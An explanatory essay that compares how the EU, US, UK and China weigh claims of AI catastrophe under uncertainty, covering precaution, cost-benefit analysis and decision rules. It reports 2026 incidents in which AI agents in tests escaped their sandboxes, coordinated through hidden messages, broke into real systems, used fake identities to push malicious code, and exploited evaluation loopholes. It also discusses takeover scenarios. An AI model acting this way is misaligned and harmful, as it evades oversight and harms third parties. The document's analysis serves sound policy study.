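# How the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China weigh claims that AI could cause a catastrophe

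## What does a claim of AI catastrophe ask a government to accept?

Since about 2023, a growing number of AI researchers and some heads of AI companies have told governments that advanced AI could cause very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over events. These catastrophic-risk claims usually come with a proposed remedy. Experts make them in testimony, which here includes hearings, written evidence, official reports and closed briefings.

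Officials who hear testimony about AI catastrophe already have procedures for judging proposed rules. Those procedures work best on harms with a long record, such as road accidents or air pollution, where past cases show how often the harm occurs and what it costs. An AI catastrophe has no past cases, so the experts who warn of one usually cannot give a reliable estimate of its probability or cost. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China deal with the lack of reliable estimates in different ways. A single claim of catastrophe also has several parts, and a government can accept one and reject another.

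### One claim in six parts

Paul Christiano, who gave Geoffrey Hinton's public lecture series, the Hinton Lectures, in November 2026, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that a person who tried to stop them would have as much success as a private citizen fighting the US military. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself.

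| Part of the claim | Christiano's version | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI systems that pursue goals and that nobody can stop | Observation of much smaller episodes; argument for the rest |
| Route to harm | Training rewards high scores, models learn to cheat and deceive for them, AI speeds up AI research, and a swarm of agents overpowers human institutions | Observation and model evaluation for the early steps; argument for the last |
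| Likelihood | "High" within three years; something like a coin flip if developers build as fast as they can | Expert judgment |
| Size of the loss | Many deaths reasonably likely; the end of human self-determination in any case | Argument |
| Remedy | Slow down now, then build up security, shared safety standards and international coordination | Argument |
| Remedy's effect | The risk falls to "something much more tolerable" (Wiblin's words) | Expert judgment, with no figure |

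The right-hand column mixes several kinds of support. An observation records something that happened without anyone arranging it. In an experiment, researchers change one condition and compare the results. A model evaluation sets an AI system a task to measure what it can do or tends to do. Expert judgment is an informed person's estimate, and argument is reasoning from premises that a listener may not share. Experimental results go out of date quickly in this field, though experiments sound like the firmest kind of support. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams played hostile groups planning a biological attack, and a language model made little difference to their plans. Models have changed so much since then that the result is weak evidence about today's.

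Christiano says that he has no quantitative model of the likelihood and no reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. His 50% estimate assumes that developers take the fastest and easiest path, and he hopes the true figure is much lower. For a world with realistic policy responses, he describes the likelihood only as "exceptionally high". Wiblin's introduction gives the estimate as perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions, which is a somewhat different claim. An official who hears only "50%" has heard a stronger claim than the one Christiano made.

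### What AI agents did in 2026

The early steps in the table have much better support than they had a year earlier, mainly because of an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some got stuck, left messages for one another on a shared server that supplied software packages, and then used flaws in that server to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Over the next days agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials to its messaging platform. Other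 agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected its test with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI checking part of this account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. They seem to have attacked mainly to find information about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the agents gained nothing.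 The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and the investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot". It is direct evidence of the hazard, because agents got around technical controls, coordinated without permission and did things that no human had told them to do. But OpenAI had switched off protections that are built into the versions its customers use. In a later evaluation, its staff found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. They also concluded that OpenAI's existing monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but these findings are about the closest available evidence of how well a remedy works,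 though the remedy is monitoring and the harm is a break-in, both far short of what Christiano has in mind.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one run, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In four others, an older model, Opus 4.7, reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data and continued after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than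 to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions), and reports no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. An official who agrees would ask for better-isolated test environments and see little reason in these cases for a slowdown.

The third disclosure came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, deliberately with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)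 reported that a second testing body disclosed more cases on the same day.

More cases followed through the autumn. An OpenAI agent bypassed the controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files, though investigators found no patient records among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). In December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

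Nobody has observed a catastrophe, or anything near one. The harm in these accounts consists of stolen credentials, exposed data and disrupted systems.

### Why the incidents yield no probability

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, AI agents acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. In another set of cybersecurity tests, they did so in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Much of this nearly 2,000-fold gap presumably comes from the set-up (which models, which tasks, how much internet access), so neither rate can be applied to ordinary use. AISI's ten runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

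Longer lists of incidents do not help much. METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security has a ledger of 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026, and that only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. Both lists count what companies chose to reveal, and calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

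Even a perfectly measured rate of break-ins would not be a rate of catastrophes. In Wiblin's summary of Christiano's lectures, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over. The disagreement is over whether more capable agents, pursuing something as petty as a test score, would take those two further steps. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. That is an expert's judgment about an observation, and another expert can look at the same transcripts and see badly sealed tests.

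The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people know or can estimate the probabilities, as an insurer can for house fires. Under uncertainty they cannot, as with the chance that two given countries will be at war in 2060. Carpenter and colleagues argue that AI presents a harder problem than Knight's uncertainty, because analysts cannot even list the events whose probabilities they want to estimate. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how it harms patients. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible AI catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those imagined but not seen, and those that have occurred. The July attack moved one kind of event, a coordinated break-in by agents that nobody directed, into the last group, but it did not show how many kinds remain unimagined.

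The strict word for Christiano's "high risk" would therefore be uncertainty, and scientists as a group have not narrowed it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on the most capable AI systems. The broadest official synthesis is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which had more than 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated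 2026). It gives governments evidence on the first rows of the table and leaves the last two rows to them.

### The numbers an official would want

Four more terms recur in every government's documents. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing £1 million, for example, has an expected cost of £10,000. Cost-benefit analysis compares a measure's total costs with its total benefits, in money where possible. A flood wall passes if it costs £1 million a year and prevents £1.5 million of expected damage. An impact assessment is the official document that sets out a proposed rule's options, costs and benefits. A ministry's assessment of compulsory smoke alarms in rented flats, for example, would cover the cost to landlords and the fires avoided. Discounting reduces future amounts by a yearly percentage to make them comparable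 with present ones. At 3% a year, £100 of damage ten years away counts as about £74 today.

For a rule against a catastrophe, the core of the calculation is short:

expected benefit = (probability without the rule − probability with the rule) × loss

Christiano's claim supplies none of the three numbers. The first is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, on the path that governments and companies would otherwise take. His coin flip is for the fastest path, which he expects to be more dangerous. For the second, the probability with the rule, he offers only "much more tolerable". The third is the size of the loss, which includes an unspecified number of deaths and the end of human self-determination, which has no market price. The cost of a slowdown is far easier to estimate, because companies can point to delayed products and lost revenue. An analyst who includes only what he can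 count will therefore find costs and no benefits.

Discounting, on the other hand, makes little difference to this claim. It is central to arguments about nuclear waste and climate change, because at 3% a year a £100 harm a century away is valued at about £5 today. The same rate reduces the value of a harm within Christiano's three years by less than a tenth. The choice of rate matters only for the losses of later generations, who would also be harmed by a takeover.

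### Four systems of different kinds

The European Union starts from the precautionary principle, which its treaties name in their article on environmental policy. EU courts have also applied the principle to health and food safety. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself bar protective measures against a serious possible harm. Judges can review how EU institutions use the principle.

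In the United States the central text is Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on analysing the benefits and costs of significant rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the same office, reviews their analyses. Presidents can replace the circular without Congress. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 text.

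The United Kingdom's Green Book is a manual from the Treasury, the finance ministry. Civil servants use it to appraise public spending and regulation, so they apply the same methods to a railway line and a safety rule. It has no statutory force, but departments that want money from the Treasury have good reason to follow it.

China has published no close counterpart to these texts for AI. Communist Party leaders set priorities in plans, speeches and decisions, and state bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration turn them into regulations, technical standards and filing requirements for companies. Outsiders can study what the party and state do, but much of how they weigh claims of catastrophe is not public.

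Legislatures can act without meeting any of these tests. Circular A-4 applies to federal agencies, so Congress could pass an AI statute with no benefit-cost analysis, and the UK Parliament can legislate whatever a Green Book appraisal shows. China's National People's Congress, which legislates under the Party's leadership, needs no such analysis either. In the EU, the Commission published an impact assessment with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but the Council and the European Parliament added the duties for general-purpose models later. The Court of Justice can strike down an EU law it finds disproportionate, but lawmakers who found Christiano persuasive could still vote for a slowdown without a figure for anything in the table.

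## How can a regulator decide when a harm has no reliable probability?

A regulator who has no reliable figures for a catastrophe still has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed several rules for this situation, and the rules often lead to different decisions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator has heard a warning like Christiano's and can carry on as before, make developers test their models and report incidents, or slow development down. The table gives the loss from each option in arbitrary units, and the figures are not estimates of the real danger.

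| Option | Loss if the warning is wrong | Loss if the warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 |
| Test and report | 4 | 604 |
| Slow down | 40 | 240 |

Testing and reporting cost 4 units in either case and prevent 400 of the 1,000 units of harm from a catastrophe. A slowdown costs 40 and prevents 800.

### What each rule would choose

Cost-benefit analysis relies on expected value, which works here only if the regulator supplies a subjective probability, a number for how strongly she believes the warning. If she puts the chance that it is right below 1%, she lets development continue unchanged. Between 1% and 9% she requires testing and reporting, and above 9% she slows development down. The calculation treats her hunch the same way it would treat an insurer's fire statistics. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, defends using such figures because,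 although they are only best guesses, they come from the people who know the technology best.

Under the maximin rule, the regulator needs no probability and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcomes are 1,000, 604 and 240, so she slows development, and she would do so even if the warning had one chance in a billion of being right. She does need to know the worst outcomes, however. If a slowdown let a less careful rival build the same system, its worst outcome would be 1,040, and she would choose testing and reporting instead.

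*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) ranks more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle by strength. The best-known weak form, in the Rio Declaration that governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and only cost-effective measures. Applied to the table, it rules out lack of proof as an argument against acting. Whether to test or to slow down still depends on comparing their costs.

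The strong form drops those limits. Kaivanto's example is the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in the United States in 1998. The statement applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, does not mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. A regulator who followed it would probably halt or slow development until developers had made their case. An even stronger form, which Kaivanto takes from a 2002 text, keeps the activity on hold until science shows that the damage will not occur. No AI developer or maker of a new aspirin could meet this standard, which Kaivanto points out is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

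Cass Sunstein, a US legal scholar who later ran OIRA, is the best-known critic of strong precaution, but he accepts a narrow version for catastrophes. *Laws of Fear* (2005) proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle": when some outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them, a regulator may reasonably try to rule out the worst one, provided that she counts the cost of doing so and looks for the cheapest effective means. In the example, she would slow down unless doing so threatened a disaster of its own. Her decision therefore depends on whether probabilities really are unavailable, because otherwise Sunstein would weigh costs and benefits.

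A regulator can also set a safety target and look for the cheapest way to reach it, without putting a price on the catastrophe. Economists call this cost-effectiveness analysis. If no loss may exceed 650 units, testing and reporting are enough, while a limit of 300 requires a slowdown. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes similar targets in aviation and nuclear power. US aviation guidance sets the limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

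Those targets state a probability, so someone has to estimate one to know whether a plant or an aircraft meets them. Koessler and her co-authors think AI risk estimates are still far too unreliable for that, and they worry that a hard limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. They suggest using a risk target to set thresholds for capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and making those thresholds the main trigger for safeguards. Evaluators can test a capability, though it is only a rough proxy for the danger.

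Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, starts from the disagreement over probabilities. Analysts test each option under many sets of assumptions and look for one that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. A common measure is regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available under the same assumptions. Suppose that experts' probabilities for the warning run from 0.1% to 15%. Across that range, testing and reporting is never more than 24 units worse than the best option, compared with 39 for a slowdown and 80 for carrying on. A regulator who wants to keep her largest possible regret as small as she can therefore chooses testing. If the range goes up to 20%, the figure for testing rises to 44 and she chooses the slowdown instead. She doesn't have to settle on a single probability, but her choice still depends on which experts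 she includes.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar method to AI. Gan imagines a regulator who minimises the chance of catastrophe while capping the services customers lose and limiting delay to 12 months. The regulator must choose a fixed rule, judged by its worst regret, before knowing how well safety research works. Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, comes within one percentage point of the best rule he tested, whether he puts the chance of catastrophe under full-speed development at 75% or 25%. He presents these figures as a conditional scenario built on other people's risk judgments. The result suggests that two officials who disagree threefold about the probability could still agree on a measure, but only if they accept the same model of how safety research reduces the danger.

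### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein objects to strong precaution because every choice a regulator makes carries risks. Banning a new drug protects patients from side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. AI might destroy humanity, or it might find cures for the worst diseases, so a principle that forbids any serious risk forbids both building AI and refusing to build it. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of a heart drug that would very probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Maximin requires the regulator to reject it. Bronwyn Howell argued in an interview with AEI, a Washington think tank, that when nobody knows which AI harms to expect, precautionary limits can block beneficial uses.

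The objection defeats a rule that treats every possible harm alike. It is weaker against the Wingspread version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. That position is consistent, but it counts harm from action more heavily than harm from inaction, and a heart patient waiting for the drug might reasonably object. The objection is weaker still against the weak form. A measure that causes more deaths than it prevents is hardly cost-effective, so officials already have to consider the harms of both acting and not acting.

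Supporters of precaution can also argue that the harms on the two sides differ in size. If Christiano is right, a slowdown delays the cures, while a takeover may end any prospect of them. But a slowdown could itself raise the chance of catastrophe. The essay *Radical Optionality* warns that strict rules may push AI development into countries with less oversight. Gan distinguishes the danger of each step up in capability from the danger that builds up every month a risky model is in use. Slowing down doesn't change the danger per step and adds months of exposure, so it makes sense only if safety research uses the extra time well enough. If either choice could lead to catastrophe, the size of the harm alone can't decide between them.

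Phillips-Robins also makes a more practical objection. For a regulator worried about a pandemic, every policy leaves some chance of the worst case, so maximin ranks them all equal, and a looser principle gives little more guidance than "Do something!" The objection to maximin depends on how the rule is read. The economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) worked out a version in which the regulator takes a range of probabilities, calculates each option's expected loss at the most pessimistic one, and picks the option with the smallest loss. In the example, a range of 0.1% to 15% gives losses of 150, 94 and 70, so the regulator slows down. Under this version, vaccines or surveillance that make a pandemic less likely count in a policy's favour. The drawback is that the most alarmed expert's estimate determines the choice.

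### Can anyone refuse to give a probability?

Policy analysts often call Knight's kind of uncertainty "deep uncertainty". Phillips-Robins thinks the idea makes no sense for people who have to make decisions. He relies first on the economist Milton Friedman, who rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because he thought people behave as if they assigned a probability to every event. Commuters may say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train, which they would not do if they thought an attack was at all likely.

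The Dutch book argument goes further and is meant to show that a person whose prices for bets break the rules of probability can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose she would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if an event happens, and also 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it does not. A bookmaker can sell her both for £1.20 and pay out £1 whatever happens, so she is sure to lose 20p. To avoid such losses, her prices have to follow the rules of probability, under which the two tickets together are worth exactly £1.

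The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, take the opposite view. They think that describing catastrophic pandemics or "our subjection to robots" in terms of probabilities misleads ourselves and others, and that we can talk about such things only through stories. In an example from the social theorist Jon Elster, a political scientist could be pressed into naming a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number.

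The Dutch book argument shows that people whose probabilities contradict one another can be exploited, but not that everyone needs a precise probability. A person who will buy the first ticket for up to 10p, sell it for 50p or more, and otherwise stay out has only a range, yet a bookmaker cannot exploit her. Phillips-Robins anticipates the objection that people can decline bets, and answers that regulators cannot, since doing nothing about climate change is itself a bet. That is true, but a forced choice does not reveal a precise belief. In the invented example, a regulator who orders testing acts as if the probability were between 1% and 9%. Another who slows development because she follows maximin acts as if it were above 9%, though she may not believe that. Friedman's "as if" describes what people do and gives no reason to trust the number.

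Kay and King's position also has a drawback. An official who hears one story about an AI takeover and another about cures that were never developed needs some way to compare them, and the more vivid story has an unfair advantage. If experts give numbers, the official can at least see how far apart they are. A range with reasons seems easier to defend than a single figure or a story alone, and several of the rules above can use a range.

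### When the expected loss has no limit

Extreme outcomes pose a separate problem for cost-benefit analysis, even when the analyst has a full set of probabilities. Extreme values are vanishingly rare in a normal distribution, such as that of adult height, but much more common in a fat-tailed one. Phillips-Robins gives share prices as an example. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, while the expected maximum under a normal distribution with the same average and spread is about 16%.

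Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who worked on climate change, combined fat tails with the way economists usually value consumption and published the result, his "dismal theorem", in 2009. Write *C* for future consumption as a share of today's. Economists commonly measure wellbeing as

U(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where γ, relative risk aversion, sets how much worse each further loss becomes. With γ = 2 this is simply −1/C. Halving consumption from today's level takes wellbeing from −1 to −2, and halving it again takes it to −4, so every halving hurts twice as much as the one before.

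If z measures the loss on a logarithmic scale, so that C = e^(−z), the harm from a loss of size z grows like e^z. The expected harm is the sum of e^z × (probability of z) over all sizes of loss. If the probabilities fall as fast as a normal distribution's, the sum is finite. If they fall only like a power of z, such as 1/z⁴, e^z grows faster than the probabilities shrink and the sum is infinite. Phillips-Robins points out that this implies society should pay almost all of its income to avert the catastrophe.

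The expected loss becomes unbounded only if risk aversion is above one, the distribution of losses on the logarithmic scale has a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Weitzman expects fat tails because of ignorance. A normal distribution has thin tails if its spread is known, but an analyst who has to estimate the spread from a few observations gets fat ones. According to Phillips-Robins, climate scientists give a 90% chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between two and five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more. With thin tails there is little chance of passing six degrees, and with fat tails there is more than a 1% chance of passing ten.

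William Nordhaus, another climate economist, answered that Weitzman's conditions leave out a wide range of uncertain situations. A second reply is that no loss is infinite. People accept small risks of death for modest rewards, and human extinction puts a floor under the calculation. Phillips-Robins accepts the floor but points out that the answer then depends on where the analyst puts it. With γ = 2, a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling to a thousandth of today's consumption adds 0.01 to the expected harm. If the floor is a millionth, the same chance adds 10, which is ten times today's entire wellbeing with the sign reversed, and no data can show which floor is right.

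The theorem matters less for AI than one might expect. The AI takeover Christiano describes is closer to a single terrible event than to a range of ever larger losses. Once an analyst assigns that event a finite loss, the expected loss cannot be infinite.

### Phillips-Robins's case for cost-benefit analysis

Phillips-Robins uses these arguments to propose changes to US practice, including an amendment to Circular A-4. He rejects the precautionary principle because regulators always act on implicit probabilities, because the principle either forbids too much or gives no guidance on which measure to take, and because cost-benefit analysis is too entrenched in Washington to replace. He thinks agencies should estimate probabilities and losses as best they can. Because fat tails can distort the result, he also wants agencies to give a rigorous qualitative justification whenever a calculation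 depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

Such calculations also raise a worry that philosophers call fanaticism. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is better than the certainty of saving one. If one keeps accepting a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people, a minuscule chance of an astronomical benefit eventually outranks everything else. The judge and scholar Richard Posner discussed a real case in which some scientists thought that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. If human extinction is valued as a $600 trillion loss, which Posner called a minimum, even a very small chance might justify a ban. Phillips-Robins replies that the more extravagant a claimed benefit is, the less weight the estimate deserves relative to what people already know about similar policies. A claim to save ten lives may be sound, while a claim to save billions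 suggests a mistake in the analysis.

The first step of his argument is the weakest, because having to choose does not commit a regulator to a probability. His criticism also mostly does not apply to weak precaution. Kaivanto reads "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration as requiring positive net benefits, which would make weak precaution compatible with cost-benefit analysis. US agencies' familiarity with cost-benefit analysis is not a reason for the EU or China to use it.

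Phillips-Robins wants a written case alongside the numbers. He faults precaution for giving no definite answer, but he does not explain which should prevail when the calculation favours a rule and the written case seems thin, or the reverse. An official who finds AI takeover outlandish could reject any rule on that ground. The discount for extravagant claims has a similar effect, since it relies on experience with comparable policies, and there is none for AI takeover. An official using this method would struggle to tell a correct warning about something unprecedented from a crank's. The worry about fanaticism does not apply to Christiano's claim, because he thinks the likelihood is high. An official who treats the probability as tiny has replaced his estimate with her own without saying so.

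### Acting now or waiting to learn

The discussion so far assumes that the regulator decides only once, but real regulators can also wait, and much of the disagreement about AI is about timing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench ineffective measures, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

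Kaivanto argues that a regulator can make two errors. A false alarm stops a harmless innovation, and a missed alarm allows a harmful one. He compares the expected losses from each using signal detection theory, a method for judging whether a faint signal is real. If the expected loss from a false alarm is comparatively small, the regulator should intervene at once. If it is very large, she should allow the innovation. In between, she should wait and monitor. The width of this middle range depends on how well scientific evidence can distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones. If it cannot distinguish them at all, the range disappears and the decision depends only on the ratio of expected losses. Kaivanto uses this limiting case to explain polarisation, because people who distrust the science rely on their own view of the losses and so reach different verdicts. The disagreement over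 AI takeover looks rather similar. However, calculating an expected loss requires a probability, so the model does not solve the original problem.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the regulator learns something in time. In the invented example, suppose she thinks the warning has a 5% chance of being right. Her best option is testing and reporting, with an expected loss of 34. If she could find out for certain beforehand whether the warning was right, she would slow development only when necessary, and her expected loss would be 12. That knowledge is worth up to 22 units, far more than the 4 units of loss that testing adds. Finding out only after the takeover would not reduce her loss.

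In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalised the related idea that keeping a choice open has value in itself when a decision cannot be undone and better information is on the way. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, uses this idea in comments to the US government to argue for holding back from regulation. It is at least as good an argument for holding back from training a dangerous model, because an AI takeover could not be reversed. Legislatures can repeal a bad rule, though companies may have moved abroad by then and officials may defend the rule long after it has stopped being useful. This difference favours early action if the danger is real and near, but much less so if regulation would only move the danger elsewhere.

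Economic models of learning do not settle the question either. According to Gan's summary of recent work, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that society should adopt a technology gradually when people learn about its risks over time, while Joshua Gans finds that learning from use generally favours faster adoption. The July attack on Hugging Face is consistent with both findings. Researchers learned a great deal about agents because OpenAI was running them, but Hugging Face suffered some of the harm.

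### The case for postponing regulation

John McGinnis, a US law professor, has argued against regulating AI to prevent a catastrophe since at least 2010. *Accelerating AI* (2010) argues that banning or inhibiting AI is not feasible and would strengthen the worst governments, because AI is so central to military power. He wanted the US government to support "friendly AI" that does not endanger people, partly because AI would help people assess the risks of other new technologies. *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) adds that the danger is neither imminent nor probable, which makes it even harder for regulators to tell which research is dangerous. In his view, national rules would help rogue states, and an international ban would fail because nobody could verify it. He recommends subsidies for safer kinds of AI, which he argues would also build up knowledge of the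 dangers.

Others give similar advice for different reasons. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the assumption that fast technological change calls for fast lawmaking. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, told Wiblin that he sees an 80–90% chance of general superintelligence within 20 years. He still thinks most current proposals for governing it are premature, and would rather wait until the problem is clearer.

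McGinnis's phrase "not probable" is itself a judgment about the disputed probability. "Not imminent" was easier to defend in 2022 than after the Hugging Face attack, though that attack fell far short of a takeover. His point about verification is also weaker now. Gan cites research suggesting that governments could monitor chips to check compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell training from ordinary use. McGinnis still has a point about telling safety research from capability research, which Gan acknowledges is harder. Subsidies also do not stop a company from building the dangerous system anyway.

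*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the most direct reply to the advice to wait. It accepts that policymakers need evidence, but argues that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect harms that are hard to document before they happen. It also notes that opponents of regulation demanded more evidence about tobacco around 1965 and about fossil fuels around 1985, and that these demands delayed rules and protected the industries. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the stronger claim that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of human extinction from AI, however uncertain its probability.

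The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. By 1965 scientists had strong statistical evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which the industry disputed. Nobody has comparable evidence of AI takeover. In both precedents the warnings also turned out to be right, and a list of warnings that proved unfounded would make waiting look better. The point about motive still applies to AI, because AI companies hold most of the relevant evidence and have money at stake in how governments interpret it.

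### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and his co-authors conclude that regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They list 15 goals of this kind and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more to meet them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers across the world agree, also asks policymakers to set up reporting systems that generate evidence from the leading developers. *Radical Optionality* is more sceptical at the outset but reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends that governments avoid heavy rules for now and build up their capacity to regulate, since that takes years and a government that starts after the capabilities arrive will be too late.

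Ball's record suggests that such rules can win over people who want to wait. In 2024 he opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models and which the governor vetoed. A year later he supported SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission's AI Office as well as to the public. A duty to report would be more useful if it also covered the runs in which nothing went wrong, along with the exact model and safeguards used. Officials could then calculate the rate of break-ins for each kind of test.

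Required tests may miss a dangerous capability because AI models, unlike cars in a crash test, now commonly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kaivanto favours regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a system for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. The limited scale reduces the harm if a danger goes unnoticed, but only if the sandbox contains the system, which OpenAI's test environment failed to do in July.

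Evidence also has to be able to change a decision. Koessler and her co-authors want companies to fix their limits in advance, because once companies have found a risk, they have strong incentives to judge it acceptable. Governments can also set limits in advance. For example, if agents break out of sealed tests in more than a stated share of runs, a law might require the developer to stop training until an outside body has approved new controls. Lawmakers would have to argue about that share without a probability of catastrophe to guide them, but inspectors could count the breakouts. A government that orders the tests without specifying a consequence has in practice chosen to wait.

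## What does the EU's precautionary principle require, and how far does it shape the AI Act?

The EU's precautionary principle is close to the weak form in the Rio Declaration, and officials who rely on it must justify their actions. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and never mentions the principle. But its duties for the most capable models look much like precautionary measures, and a voluntary code that companies use to comply with those duties does mention the principle.

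### From a treaty article to a procedure

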